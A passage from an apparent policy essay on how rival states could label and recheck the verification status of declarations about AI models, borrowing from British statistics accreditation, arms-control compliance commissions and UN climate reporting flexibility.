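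Published criteria make it harder for officials to overstate how well a figure was checked. States could agree that a figure counts as verified only if the checker chose the sample at random, tested at least a stated number of items and obtained the evidence directly. Each label would name the edition of the criteria, so that a reader could see when the definition had changed. If the label also has specific fields, officials who exaggerate have to state something false. They can defend "thorough checks" almost whatever they did, but if they claim to have repeated 59 stretches of training, an inspector can ask for the 59 results.

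A neutral body, or inspectors from both states, could then recheck some of the labels. If a government has issued 100 labels and inflated 10 of them, a random recheck of 20 has about a 90% chance of including at least one inflated label. If it has inflated only the most important label, the chance is 20%. Inspectors should therefore always recheck the few labels on which the rival's decisions depend, and choose the others at random.

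Governments also have to suspend or withdraw labels when circumstances change. OSR's *Cancelled or suspended accreditations* describes the two steps in the British system. If a producer plans to fix a problem within a year, OSR suspends the accreditation and restores it after a light review. If OSR cancels the accreditation, the producer needs a new assessment to regain it. For AI declarations, states could agree in advance on events that suspend a label, such as a new version of the model, a change of counting rule, a refusal to give checkers access they previously had, or a business deal between company X and its auditor.

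Automatic suspension would also make a downgrade less insulting. When OSR cancelled the suspended accreditation of figures based on Britain's Labour Force Survey, its head, Ed Humpherson, wrote in *Accreditation status of Labour Force Survey and Annual Population Survey statistics* that the decision did not reflect concerns about the trustworthiness of the organisations producing the figures. A government could more easily accept a lower label on those terms than after an accusation of cheating.

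The British model depends on a regulator that can overrule the producers, and no one has that power over rival states. Those states could at least set up a joint commission to record disputed labels, like the one the United States and the Soviet Union created in 1972 to discuss compliance with their arms agreements. The commission could not force a government to lower its label, but other readers would see that the rival had challenged it.

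### Discouraging declarations

Honest labels may also make some governments declare less. A ministry that would have sent an unchecked figure might send nothing if it had to print "forwarded unchecked" beside it. The rival government would then have one less claim to compare with its own intelligence.

Climate negotiators faced a similar problem with developing countries that lacked the staff to follow every reporting rule. Under the Paris Agreement, these countries may use looser versions of some rules if they identify the rule, explain what they lack and estimate when they will improve. The *GHG Inventory Review Training Course* from the UN climate body (UNFCCC) includes the abbreviation "FX" for this flexibility. According to the UNFCCC, the options for showing it in the tables included footnotes, a new notation key, explanatory boxes and hiding the blank rows and columns. Hiding them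 would make the tables tidier, but readers could not tell that anything was missing.

An AI agreement could similarly let a government use a low label for a limited time if it gives a reason and a date for the next check. "Forwarded unchecked; inspections begin in June 2027" is less embarrassing than "forwarded unchecked" alone, and the rival can hold the government to the date. This would suit a country with a new AI office better than the United States or China, which could afford inspectors.

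States could also make omissions more visible by using the same list of lines in every declaration. A government that left out a figure would then have to enter "not declared", which looks worse than a figure with a low label. The experiments suggest that governments may overestimate the embarrassment of a low label, since the students in the study by Bhaskar and colleagues still had fair confidence in figures with limited assurance. An intelligence analyst would be harder to convince, but would probably still prefer an unchecked figure to none.
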